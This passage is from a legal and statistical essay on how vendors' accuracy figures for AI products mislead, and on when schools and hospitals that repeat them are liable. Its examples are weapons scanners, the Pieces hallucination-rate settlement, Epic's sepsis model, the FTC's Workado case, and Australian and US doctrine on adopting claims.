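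The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate *d*, the false alarm rate *f* and the proportion *p* of arrivals that involve a gun, known as the base rate:

share of real alarms = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The scanner will almost certainly catch both guns. It will also raise about 2,700 false alarms, which is 1% of the 269,998 arrivals without a gun. About one alarm in 1,365 (0.07%) will be real. Even on a morning when a pupil brings a gun, staff can expect about 15 false alarms alongside the real one.

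The scanner is still 99% accurate, because it gives the right result for 99% of arrivals. Nearly all of its alarms are false, but a parent could easily take the figure to mean that 99 in 100 are real. She could also take it to mean that the scanner catches 99 guns in 100. That is true here, but the accuracy figure doesn't establish it, because accuracy would still round to 99.0% if the scanner caught only one of the two guns. Treating every arrival as unarmed, with no scanner at all, would be correct for 269,998 of the 270,000 arrivals, an accuracy of more than 99.99%.

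False alarm rates in practice can be much higher than 1%. If staff had to search a quarter of pupils by hand, as in Spartanburg, the school in the example would have 375 false alarms every morning, and about one alarm in 34,000 would be real.

The scanner can still be useful. A bag search is a small inconvenience if it stops a shooting, and a school might reasonably accept 15 needless searches a day. It could then tell parents, "We expect to stop about 15 pupils each morning, and almost none of them will have a weapon." Parents would learn more from that sentence than from the accuracy figure, and they could check it against what their children tell them.

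### Fewer than one error in 100,000

It takes an enormous number of checks to show that an error almost never happens. Pieces later advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the 0.1% it had announced in 2023. The product may have improved since then. The company's chief executive had said that the error rate was falling quickly and that he expected it to drop below one in a million.

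If physicians check 100,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination, that does not prove the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no error in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, physicians would still have about a 37% chance of finding none in 100,000 checks.

The usual standard is 95% confidence. Here that means checking enough summaries that, if the error rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of summaries, gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, or about 300,000 summaries. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After *n* operations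 without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

The older claim of 0.1% would have needed only about 3,000 summaries without a severe error. A single severe error among the 300,000 would raise the number needed for the newer claim to about 474,000. By the same rule, a scanner vendor would need about 300 staged attempts to bring a gun through, with no misses, to support a detection rate of at least 99%.

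Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking summaries thoroughly is slow. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Looking only for severe errors would presumably be quicker, but still a huge task.

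A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to save physicians' time, but a severe error that the second AI misses never reaches a physician and so isn't counted. If that AI caught only half of the severe errors, Pieces would need 600,000 sampled summaries with no confirmed error to support its claim. Pieces therefore also needs evidence of how often the second AI misses severe errors.

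### The Texas settlement

Texas investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. Attorney General Ken Paxton's office said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using the product.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries by severity. The lack of a common system is a fair defence against the charge of breaking an accepted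 standard, but it is also a reason to distrust the rate on its own, since a hospital that reads "severe hallucination rate" cannot know which errors the company regards as severe.

The announcement gave no measured error rate to compare with the company's, and Paxton's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the settlement how often the summaries are wrong. The reasonable basis rule helps here because a regulator can ask what evidence the company had when it published its figure, without having to measure the true rate itself.

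Pieces paid no penalty. It agreed to clearly disclose what any metric it advertises means and how the metric was calculated. It must also give customers documentation on the kinds of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, their known limitations and risks, and misuses that make errors more likely. This documentation goes to hospitals, so patients will see it only if a hospital shows them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one.

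Hospital officials can also lend such figures credibility. In the company's 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land called the system "remarkable" and cited the low percentage of edits clinicians had made to its summaries. Few edits might mean few errors, or that busy clinicians did not notice the errors or did not stop to correct them.

### True for the vendor, false for the hospital

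Even a figure that the vendor measured carefully may be wrong for a particular deployer. The best-documented example is software that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018.

Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model.

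In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations there. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it sent alerts for 18% of patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

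Yet Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. In his view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Such a model may score well but help little with cases that clinicians miss.

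*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports the Michigan result. It pooled three studies of the first version and got 0.65. In one of those studies, scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even an independent figure from one hospital would have been a poor guide to another. Two more of Epic's models, which predict readmission and the need for end-of-life care, also did worse than the company had reported. However, its model for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported. Given these mixed results, a hospital cannot assume that vendor figures are either accurate or always inflated.

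Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, which confirmed Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site. Singh, one of the model's best-known critics, was an author of this study too.

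A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When the researchers set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alarm threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, the results excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis because they became ill in the first hour, before the blood count that the model needs. The study also did not examine whether fewer patients died, so a hospital could not cite it as evidence that the software saves lives.

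All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The model caught 62% of those cases and raised a false alarm in 12.4% of the other hospitalisations. The formula from the school example gives the same result the researchers found, that 14.5% of alerts were real. There were about six false alerts for every true one.

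The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most studies use only the highest score from each patient's stay, or from the hours before sepsis began, and on that basis the AUROC was 0.86. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour on the same data, it fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues think both methods have weaknesses, but the hourly count is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives the alerts one at a time.

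If a hospital told patients "our sepsis software is 86% accurate" because the software had an AUROC of 0.86, the claim would be false. That AUROC does not mean that 86% of alerts are correct or that 86% of patients are classified correctly. The hospital would also need to say which version it uses. According to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals had the second version as of August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

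### Workado's borrowed number

The FTC's August 2025 complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* concerns an Arizona company that took an accuracy figure from someone else's tests. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to people who write marketing copy. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI models, and said that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

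According to the FTC, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of writing, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado advertised only the 98.3% figure, although its customers mostly wrote these other kinds of text.

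In its April 2025 press release, the FTC said Workado's tool had an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general text. In the complaint, 53.2% is the detection rate, and the accuracy, which also counts human writing that the model correctly did not flag, is 74.5%. The case against Workado is strong with either number, but the mistake shows how easily a press office can report one measure as another, even at an agency that polices such claims.

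The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), which explains the order as first proposed, also lists a duty to describe the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. A customer, or a school thinking of quoting the claim to parents, could then see what kind of text the company had tested its detector on.

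## Passing on a claim, adopting it and endorsing it

The Norwegian students reached 98.3% accuracy on academic abstracts, but Workado presented that figure as the accuracy of its own product. Its statement would have been true if it had attributed the figure to the students and said that it applied to academic abstracts. A school district that repeats a vendor's figure has a similar choice of wording, and its responsibility depends largely on that choice.

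### Three different statements

A speaker passes on a claim by reporting that someone else made it, as in "The vendor says its cameras detect guns with 99% accuracy." That sentence is true if the vendor said so, even if the cameras don't work. A speaker who makes clear that a statement is someone else's, and doesn't vouch for it, is a mere conduit.

A speaker adopts someone else's statement by presenting it so that a reasonable audience takes it as the speaker's own. For example, when a school district says "Our cameras detect guns with 99% accuracy", the statement is true only if the figure is right, and it implies that the district has good grounds for the figure.

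An endorsement is a statement that the audience takes as the honest opinion or finding of someone other than the seller. The statement "Our safety team assessed these cameras and recommends them" is true only if the team did assess the cameras and believes its recommendation.

A speaker who passes on a claim adopts it when the audience can no longer tell that the claim is someone else's, or when the speaker adds words that vouch for it. Adoption becomes endorsement when the audience takes the speaker's own judgement or experience as a further reason to believe the claim. A speaker can also go straight from passing on a claim to endorsing it. For example, "The vendor reports 99%, and our experts see no reason to doubt it" names the source and still endorses the figure. Australian courts tend to group adoption and endorsement together as "adopting or endorsing", because either can make the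 speaker responsible. American advertising rules treat endorsement separately.

### The Australian test

Australia's Trade Practices Act 1974 prohibited companies from engaging in misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce", and the country's current consumer law has an equivalent rule. A company can break this rule even when it acts honestly and carefully, so the courts had to decide whether a company also breaks it by innocently passing on someone else's false claim.

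In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), Miles and Sue Yorke had bought a business after a land agent, Ross Lucas's company, passed on the seller's false figures for its average weekly turnover. A 1990 case note in the Melbourne University Law Review, *Yorke v. Lucas; Hamilton v. Whitehead*, explains that the trial judge held the agent's company liable although it did not know the figures were false. He cleared Lucas personally, and the High Court, Australia's highest court, agreed. A person who is merely involved in a company's breach is liable only if they know the facts that make its conduct misleading.

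The agent's company had not appealed, but four of the five judges doubted that it should have been liable. They thought a company probably does not mislead anyone if it is apparently not the source of the information and expressly or impliedly disclaims any belief in its truth, "merely passing it on for what it is worth". Lucas had come close to doing this. Justice Hayne of the High Court of Australia later recalled evidence that Lucas told the buyers he "had no figure work to confirm" the amounts and had only the seller's answers to his questions.

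The judges' remark was not part of the decision, and it was narrow. To meet its conditions, a speaker must name the source and make clear that it takes no position on whether the information is true.

The High Court of Australia applied the idea to a marketing document in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004). In February 1997 Jeffrey Butcher and Judith Radford bought a waterfront house north of Sydney at auction for A$1.36 million. The estate agent's glossy brochure reproduced a surveyor's diagram from 1980, which showed the swimming pool wholly inside the boundary. The couple wanted to move the pool, and their designer and builder, relying on the diagram, told them they could. After the auction they learned that the boundary appeared to run through the pool and that the authorities would not let them move it.

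Both sides of the brochure carried a notice in small type that the information came from sources "we believe to be reliable", that nobody guaranteed its accuracy, and that readers should make their own enquiries. The couple recovered A$200,000 of their deposit from the seller. They also sued the agent, but lost by three votes to two.

The majority held that the agent had communicated the seller's claim without adopting or endorsing it. They considered the parties, the type of deal and the contents of the brochure. The agent was a small suburban firm that did not claim to be able to check land titles, which is work for surveyors and solicitors. The buyers were shrewd, were making a large investment, had professional advisers and had had the brochure for twelve days. Anyone could see that a surveyor had drawn the diagram. The buyers had not noticed the disclaimers, but the majority thought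 that reasonable buyers in their position would have read the whole brochure, which was a single sheet of paper.

The majority did not say that a disclaimer always works, and they accepted that a different approach might suit people "of limited experience acting without professional advice in rushed circumstances". They also distinguished an earlier case in which a disclaimer had not protected an agent, John G Glass, that gave the lettable area of a building as 180 square metres when it was 137.4. That agent had advertised itself as a consultant to institutional investors and had not said where the figure came from, and an estate agent might well measure floor area itself.

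Justice McHugh, dissenting, thought the agent had made the diagram its own by putting it in a sales brochure and leaving out the surveyor's name. Readers could tell that someone else had drawn it, but not who. He also gave weight to the fact that, after the agent handed over the brochure, its principal, Lachlan Elder, stood at the house while the couple discussed moving the pool and did nothing to correct their mistake about the boundary. In McHugh's view, a disclaimer protects a speaker only if it removes the false impression, which small print at the foot of a brochure rarely does.

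Justice Kirby, also dissenting, wrote that if agents could escape liability so easily, the court "might just as well fold up the Act and put it away". The agent had printed the diagram voluntarily, to sell the house and earn its fee.

The majority and the dissenters disagreed mainly about how a reader responds to a disclaimer. The majority assumed a careful buyer who reads it and asks a surveyor, while the dissenters assumed one who sees a clear diagram from a professional firm and believes it, as the real buyers did. The majority's assumption is defensible for a million-dollar purchase with solicitors involved. It would be much harder to defend for a parent reading a school letter, who has no comparable expert to ask.

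In *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), a High Court of Australia case, Google had done far less than the estate agent. Between 2005 and 2008 it displayed paid links that used the names of the advertisers' competitors or other businesses. Someone who searched for "honda .com.au" saw a link with those words as its headline, but it led to Carsales, a classified advertising site. By the time of the appeal, nobody disputed that the links were misleading. A lower court had held Google liable because its technology produced the links in response to the user's search.

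All five High Court judges ruled for Google. Three of them said in a joint judgment that the test was whether, in all the circumstances, ordinary and reasonable members of the relevant audience would think the company had adopted or endorsed the statement. Here the advertisers had chosen the headlines, text, web addresses and keywords, and the links appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links", so users would have understood them as advertisers' messages. A Google employee had sent Carsales a list of keywords to approve, including "Honda .com.au", but the judges did not think the evidence proved that Google, rather than the advertisers, had chosen the keywords.

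Justice Hayne agreed with the result but rejected the test as a general rule. He reasoned that the Act prohibited misleading conduct, and that publishing an advertisement is conduct. A reader who knows that a car dealer paid for an advertisement may still believe the price in it. He also pointed to a defence in the Act for publishers who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that an advertisement was unlawful. He thought the defence would have almost no purpose if publishers were liable only for advertisements they had endorsed. The joint judgment replied that a publisher might adopt a claim without realising that it was misleading, and would then need the defence.

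Hayne's objection is strong for repeated claims. Naming the source lets the audience know whom to blame, but it may not make them less likely to believe the claim. A parent may know that the 99% figure came from the vendor and still stop asking for metal detectors because the school seems satisfied with it.

Two commentaries describe how an intermediary could lose the protection Google had. The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court finds Google not responsible for misleading 'sponsored links'* (2013) suggests that adding text or a graphic that the advertiser did not supply might be enough. Mulcahy and Paterson, writing on a University of Melbourne blog also in 2013, saw control as the pivotal issue and thought a website operator might adopt a misleading post by replying with a positive comment, or by leaving it up after learning that it was misleading. On that view, Upper Darby's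 decision to leave its letter about Evolv's scanners online after the FTC sued the company would matter as much as the letter's original wording.

### American approaches

American law has no single test of this kind, but it has developed a similar distinction for shops. In *Outlaw Laboratory v. Shenoor Enterprise*, a Texas case described by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a supplement maker sued convenience stores for selling a rival's product with allegedly false claims on the packaging. The court held that merely selling the product did not make the stores liable for the claims.

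The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulator, examined displays in Rite Aid's pharmacies. A large panel above shelves of medicines and supplements bore the words "#1 Health Care Professional Recommended Brands". Rite Aid agreed to drop the claims, so NAD never ruled on whether they were true, but it explained that it generally attributes in-store claims to the manufacturer when they are clearly part of the manufacturer's branded marketing. If a display reasonably suggests that the claims are the retailer's own, or that the retailer endorses them, the retailer must substantiate them.

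Under NAD's guidance, a retailer may use the manufacturer's evidence, but it must look into that evidence and not "just rely upon a vendor's mere assertion of accuracy". NAD reasoned that shoppers often trust what retailers tell them and look to them for guidance, which applies at least as well to a hospital. However, the guidance concerned shops, and NAD cannot impose penalties. Courts can go further. In *Porter & Dietsch v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court largely upheld an order against a retail chain that had run a supplier's diet-pill advertisements.

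Securities law, which governs what companies and brokers tell investors, defines more precisely who "makes" a statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared the maker to a speaker, who takes the credit or blame for a speech even when a speechwriter drafted it. By that reasoning, a superintendent who signs a vendor's template letter makes the statements in it, even if he changes only the date.

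The rule left a gap for people who knowingly spread a lie that somebody else had made. The Supreme Court closed much of it in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, had emailed prospective investors about a company developing a way to turn waste into energy. He wrote that it had $10 million in "confirmed assets", although it had recently disclosed total assets of less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content and approved the emails, so a lower court had found that Lorenzo was not the maker. But he had sent them under his own name and title, and invited the recipients to call him with questions.

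The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that someone who knowingly spreads false statements with intent to defraud can be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme, even if he did not make them. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that this left little of the distinction the court had drawn in *Janus*. The ruling applies only to securities and requires an intent to defraud, which an ordinary school official would not have. Still, it shows that naming the true author of a statement does not excuse someone who passes it on knowing that it is false.

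The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pursued Lorenzo, also covered links in its 2008 guidance on company websites. Under that guidance, a company can become responsible for someone else's information through "entanglement", which means helping to prepare it, or "adoption", which means explicitly or implicitly approving it afterwards. A company that links to one flattering article is more likely to have adopted it than a company that links to all recent coverage, good and bad. The SEC does not consider a disclaimer sufficient on its own. Entanglement could also apply to vendors. Evolv's staff helped officials in Louisville prepare a board presentation, so under this approach Evolv would share responsibility for the parts it had shaped.

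### What an endorsement implies

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, are nonbinding guidance on how the agency applies the law on deceptive advertising to testimonials and recommendations. They define an endorsement as an advertising or promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser, even if the advertiser holds the same views. Evolv's press release quoting Loran Hill of the Clovis school district fits this definition well. A district's letter to its own families fits less well because the Guides are about marketing, but they are still a useful standard for what such a letter implies.

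The FTC expects more of expert endorsers, who can be institutions as well as individuals. If an advertisement presents an endorser as an expert, the endorser must have the relevant expertise and must have used it to evaluate the product. The evaluation must be at least as thorough as someone with that expertise would normally need to support the conclusion. If the advertisement implies a comparison with rival products, the expert must have made one.

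People take an organisation's endorsement as a collective judgement, freer of personal quirks than one person's opinion, so the organisation must also reach it by a process that ensures it fairly reflects that collective judgement. If an advertisement presents the organisation as an expert, the organisation must also use recognised experts or suitable standards that it had already adopted.

In one of the FTC's examples, a drug manufacturer advertises that a large metropolitan hospital chose its non-prescription product over competing ones. The hospital chose it only because the manufacturer packs each dose separately, and the public cannot buy the product in that form. The FTC considers the advertisement deceptive because consumers would assume that the hospital chose the drug for reasons that matter to consumers. A hospital might similarly choose an AI product because it works with the hospital's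 existing records system. If the vendor then advertises that a leading hospital selected it, patients will probably think that doctors found it more accurate than the alternatives.

On this standard, a hospital that endorses software for summarising patients' records implies that qualified clinicians compared a reasonable number of summaries with the records, and that the hospital, not just one enthusiastic doctor, reached the conclusion. The Houston hospital official who praised the Pieces system cited how little clinicians edited its summaries, but that does not replace comparing the summaries with the records.

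Schools are harder to classify as expert or ordinary endorsers. Few parents would regard a head teacher as an expert on electromagnetic sensors. An ordinary endorser may describe her own experience without running laboratory tests, so a head teacher could honestly write that morning queues last ten minutes. But Upper Darby's letter about the scanners came from its director of public safety, and a parent could reasonably assume that someone with that title had assessed whether the scanners find weapons. Organisations that are not experts must also follow a fair process. An endorsement from Charlotte-Mecklenburg that left out its notes on the missed Glock would not fairly reflect what the district knew.

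The Guides also warn that endorsers may be liable for statements they know or should know are deceptive, and require them to disclose payments and other material connections.

### Five ways to repeat the same figure

Suppose again that a vendor advertises 99% accuracy, the figure is false, and the school district has not checked it. The district could present the claim to parents in at least five ways.

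The district could add a plain link to its safety page that reads "The manufacturer's website has more information." A parent who follows it will see the vendor's name and logo and understand that the vendor is speaking. The district is only passing on the claim and hardly needs a disclaimer. But if the link reads "See how accurately our new cameras detect guns," the district is telling the parent what she will find and that it is true, so it has adopted the claim before she clicks.

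The district could write, "The company says the cameras are 99% accurate." This is enough in the minutes of a board meeting, where readers expect a record of what each side said. It is probably not enough in a letter meant to reassure families, because the superintendent has picked this claim from everything the vendor told him, and parents will infer that he believes it. He has identified the source, as the judges in *Yorke* required, but has not disclaimed belief. He could do that by adding, "We have not tested this figure, and we know of no independent test." The estate agent's advice to make one's own enquiries would be useless here, since parents cannot test whether the cameras detect guns.

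A vendor's PDF on the district's website falls between these. If it keeps the vendor's branding and sits among the bids and contracts, it resembles the manufacturer's displays that NAD attributes to the manufacturer. If the district posts it under the heading "How we keep your children safe", it looks more like the diagram in the estate agent's brochure, and the dissenters in *Butcher* would readily find that the district had adopted it. Removing the vendor's logo would strengthen the case for adoption. In *Gardam v George Wills* (1988), an Australian judge held that a clothing wholesaler had adopted the text on the labels of children's sleepwear because the labels named no author and the wholesaler had added no disclaimer.

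A general notice at the foot of the website would not help much. In a case about a brochure that overstated a building's possibilities, another Australian judge observed that a buyer may know about a blanket disclaimer and still be influenced by a particular claim. The notice should be beside the PDF and mention the accuracy figure.

A superintendent who repeats the same figure in a letter to parents, "Our new camera system detects guns with 99% accuracy", clearly adopts the claim, because he names no source. This is so even though the vendor wrote the template, because parents never see it. A footnote reading "based on manufacturer's data" would be better than nothing, but many parents would stop reading before they reached it, so he would do better to rewrite the sentence. If he adds "we chose this system because it is the most accurate available", he also endorses the claim and implies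 that the district compared the system with others.

Finally, the superintendent might round the figure up. If the vendor's figure was 98.6%, writing "99%" cuts the stated error rate from 1.4% to 1%, or by more than a quarter. Writing "virtually 100%" implies that there are almost no errors. Neither attribution nor a disclaimer would fix this, because the vendor never made the claim. Even "The company says 100%" would be false. The rounded figure is the district's own claim, and perfect evidence for 98.6% would not substantiate it.

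### Can a school or hospital be a mere conduit?

There is a good argument that an institution responsible for people's safety cannot pass on a safety claim without vouching for it, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can. The estate agent in *Butcher* could plausibly take no view on where the boundary lay, because it was not going to live in the house. But a school that has installed the cameras has already acted on the claim, by spending public money and perhaps by deciding against metal detectors. It would be strange for the superintendent then to say that he is passing on the accuracy figure "for what it is worth", and parents would be right not to believe him. They expect a school to have satisfied itself that a safety device works before using it on their children.

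The argument is stronger for hospitals because they have relevant expertise. The majority in *Butcher* excused the agent partly because checking land titles was outside its trade. Judging whether a diagnostic tool suits a hospital's patients is much closer to the hospital's ordinary work, so a hospital resembles John G Glass, the consultant who should have known the floor area. A school district can more credibly say it cannot test detection software, though Spartanburg ran a simple test.

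If institutions were always treated as adopting the claims they pass on, they would have a reason to be less open. A district might stop publishing vendors' bids and test reports if it became responsible for every sentence in them. Parents and reporters would then lose the documents they need to check the district's own claims. Public bodies also have to release many documents on request, and doing so doesn't imply that they agree with the contents.

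A school or hospital can arguably pass on a document without vouching for it, but it can seldom do the same with a claim it uses to reassure people. When it uses a vendor's figure in a message about safety, the audience will usually assume that the institution vouches for the figure, even if the sentence begins "the company says". The institution can prevent this by stating explicitly that nobody there has checked the figure. Many officials would hesitate to write that, since parents would immediately ask why the school had bought the cameras.

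A school that successfully disclaims the figure shows only that it did not make the false statement. It may still have been careless to rely on the cameras without checking them, and a parent could sue over that without disputing the disclaimer.

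## Whether good faith excuses the deployer

Most officials who repeat a false accuracy figure probably believe it. The vendor gave them the number, and few would publicly endorse a claim they expected to be disproved. Whether their honesty protects them depends on the standard of fault the law applies.

### Strict liability, knowledge and reasonable care

In the invented case, the superintendent tells families that the cameras detect guns with 99% accuracy, and the figure is false. Under strict liability, the false statement is enough to make him liable, whatever he knew and however careful he was. Under a knowledge standard, liability depends on whether he knew the figure was false, though courts often treat a speaker who suspected the truth and avoided finding out as if he had known. Under a standard of reasonable care, it depends on whether he did what a careful official in his position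 would have done before sending the letter.

Suppose the official copied the number from the vendor's brochure. He is liable under strict liability but not under a knowledge standard. Under reasonable care he is probably liable, because he never asked how the vendor had measured it. Now suppose he had asked for the test report and paid an engineer to read it, but the vendor had falsified the data. He would be liable only under strict liability, because a careful official could hardly have done more.

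Courts and tribunals use all three standards. *Moffatt* was decided on reasonable care and *Lorenzo* on knowledge, while Australian law can hold a company liable for a misleading statement it made honestly.

A single law can also use one standard to decide whether someone broke it and another to decide the consequences. An American appeals court did this in 1979 in a case about a shop that had repeated its supplier's claims.

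### The drugstore that ran its supplier's advertisements

The Seventh Circuit's *Porter & Dietsch, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979) concerned X-11, a nonprescription weight-loss tablet that Porter & Dietsch packaged and sold by mail and through drugstores. Its advertisements told readers to "eat what you want and slim down", described the tablet as a recent achievement of laboratory science, and included testimonials from people who had lost 40, 50 or 80 pounds.

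The active ingredient was a mild appetite suppressant that other products had contained for years. A leaflet inside each box set out what expert witnesses called a starvation or semi-starvation diet. Nobody disputed that the tablets would not reduce weight without a severe diet. The advertisements also left out the box's warning for people with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or thyroid disease. Joseph Furth, the advertising agency's account executive, had written to the company's president about similar products, saying that "the pills will not reduce weight one iota".

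Pay'n Save, a drugstore chain, had no part in writing the advertisements. It ran them under its own name after joining the company's co-operative advertising programme, which supplied the finished advertisements and instructions for publishing them. The record contained no evidence that Pay'n Save knew the claims were false or unsupported. The FTC still found that it had broken the law, along with the maker and the agency.

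Pay'n Save argued that it should not be liable for other people's advertisements when it did not know they were false. The court disagreed because section 12 of the FTC Act makes it unlawful for anyone "to disseminate, or cause to be disseminated, any false advertisement" and does not mention the advertiser's state of mind. Another section of the Act protects advertising agencies and media from criminal liability in some circumstances, so Congress knew how to write an exemption when it wanted one. The court concluded that section 12 imposes strict liability, even on a retailer that does not know an advertisement is false.

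Pay'n Save would probably also have lost under a standard of reasonable care. The FTC had found that the mismatch between the advertisements and the leaflet in the box "should have been obvious" if the chain had compared them critically. The court called this conclusion undoubtedly correct but did not need it to decide the case. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's officials were in a similar position because they had Spartanburg's notes about the missed Glock and still used Evolv's information with parents.

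Good faith did help Pay'n Save get a narrower order. The FTC had barred the chain from running prohibited claims for any diet product, the same restriction it placed on the ad agency, which had knowingly taken part in the deception. The court said a party's culpability has "an important bearing" on the relief. It saw no substantial danger that Pay'n Save would deceive people about other companies' diet products, so it limited the chain's restriction to Porter & Dietsch's.

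Pay'n Save's punishment was therefore light. It had to stop running one supplier's false advertisements, which an honest retailer should want to do anyway. The ruling would have been much harsher if the same strict standard had required the chain to compensate everyone who bought the tablets.

### Which AI products section 12 could reach

Section 12 applies to advertisements likely to induce people, directly or indirectly, to buy food, drugs, devices, services or cosmetics. The Act defines "device" much as medical law does, as an instrument or similar article for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for affecting the body. Congress added "services" in 1994, after Pay'n Save lost its case, and did not define the word.

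AI software that reads scans or predicts sepsis is plausibly a device, and a hospital that advertises AI-assisted scans is also selling a service. The hospital therefore closely resembles Pay'n Save, since it repeats the maker's claim under its own name to attract bookings. A clinic that promotes an AI therapy app to paying clients would be in the same position.

A weapons scanner has nothing to do with disease, so it is not a device in this sense. Remote monitoring of a school's cameras might count as a service. But section 12 covers only advertisements likely to induce a purchase, and a superintendent who writes to families about cameras the district has already bought is not asking them to buy anything. A letter that Evolv shows to other districts comes closer to meeting this requirement, because those districts might buy scanners after reading it.

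Where section 12 does not apply, the FTC can use section 5, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The agency must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them, but it does not have to prove intent to deceive, as the Seventh Circuit noted. Section 5 lacks the phrase about disseminating an advertisement, though, and the court said in its last footnote that it was not deciding whether Pay'n Save was directly liable under section 5. The argument would therefore shift to whether the deployer had made the claim its own or only passed it on. Whether the FTC can bring a case against a public school is a separate question.

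A deployer's knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers. The FTC can still seek refunds after winning an order in its own proceedings, but it must persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. To collect civil penalties for breaking one of its rules, it must show actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. A deployer that honestly repeated a false figure could therefore be ordered to stop without having to pay anything.

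### A safe harbour for clothes

The FTC has sometimes decided in advance not to pursue honest retailers. Federal law requires accurate labels on textiles, wool and furs, and a shop can protect itself by getting a signed guaranty from its supplier and relying on it in good faith. The supplier must be in the United States, so a shop that imports directly from a foreign factory cannot get this protection.

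In a 2013 enforcement policy statement, the FTC said it would not bring cases against retailers in this position unless they embellished or misrepresented the manufacturer's claims, sold the goods under their own private label, or knew or should have known that the sale or marketing would break the law. The last condition holds retailers to a standard of reasonable care.

To meet similar conditions, a school district could quote the vendor's figure but not round it up. It would struggle to meet them if it wrote "our new camera system" and never named the vendor, since that hides the source much as a private label does. It would also have to act on any evidence it had, which Charlotte-Mecklenburg did not do.

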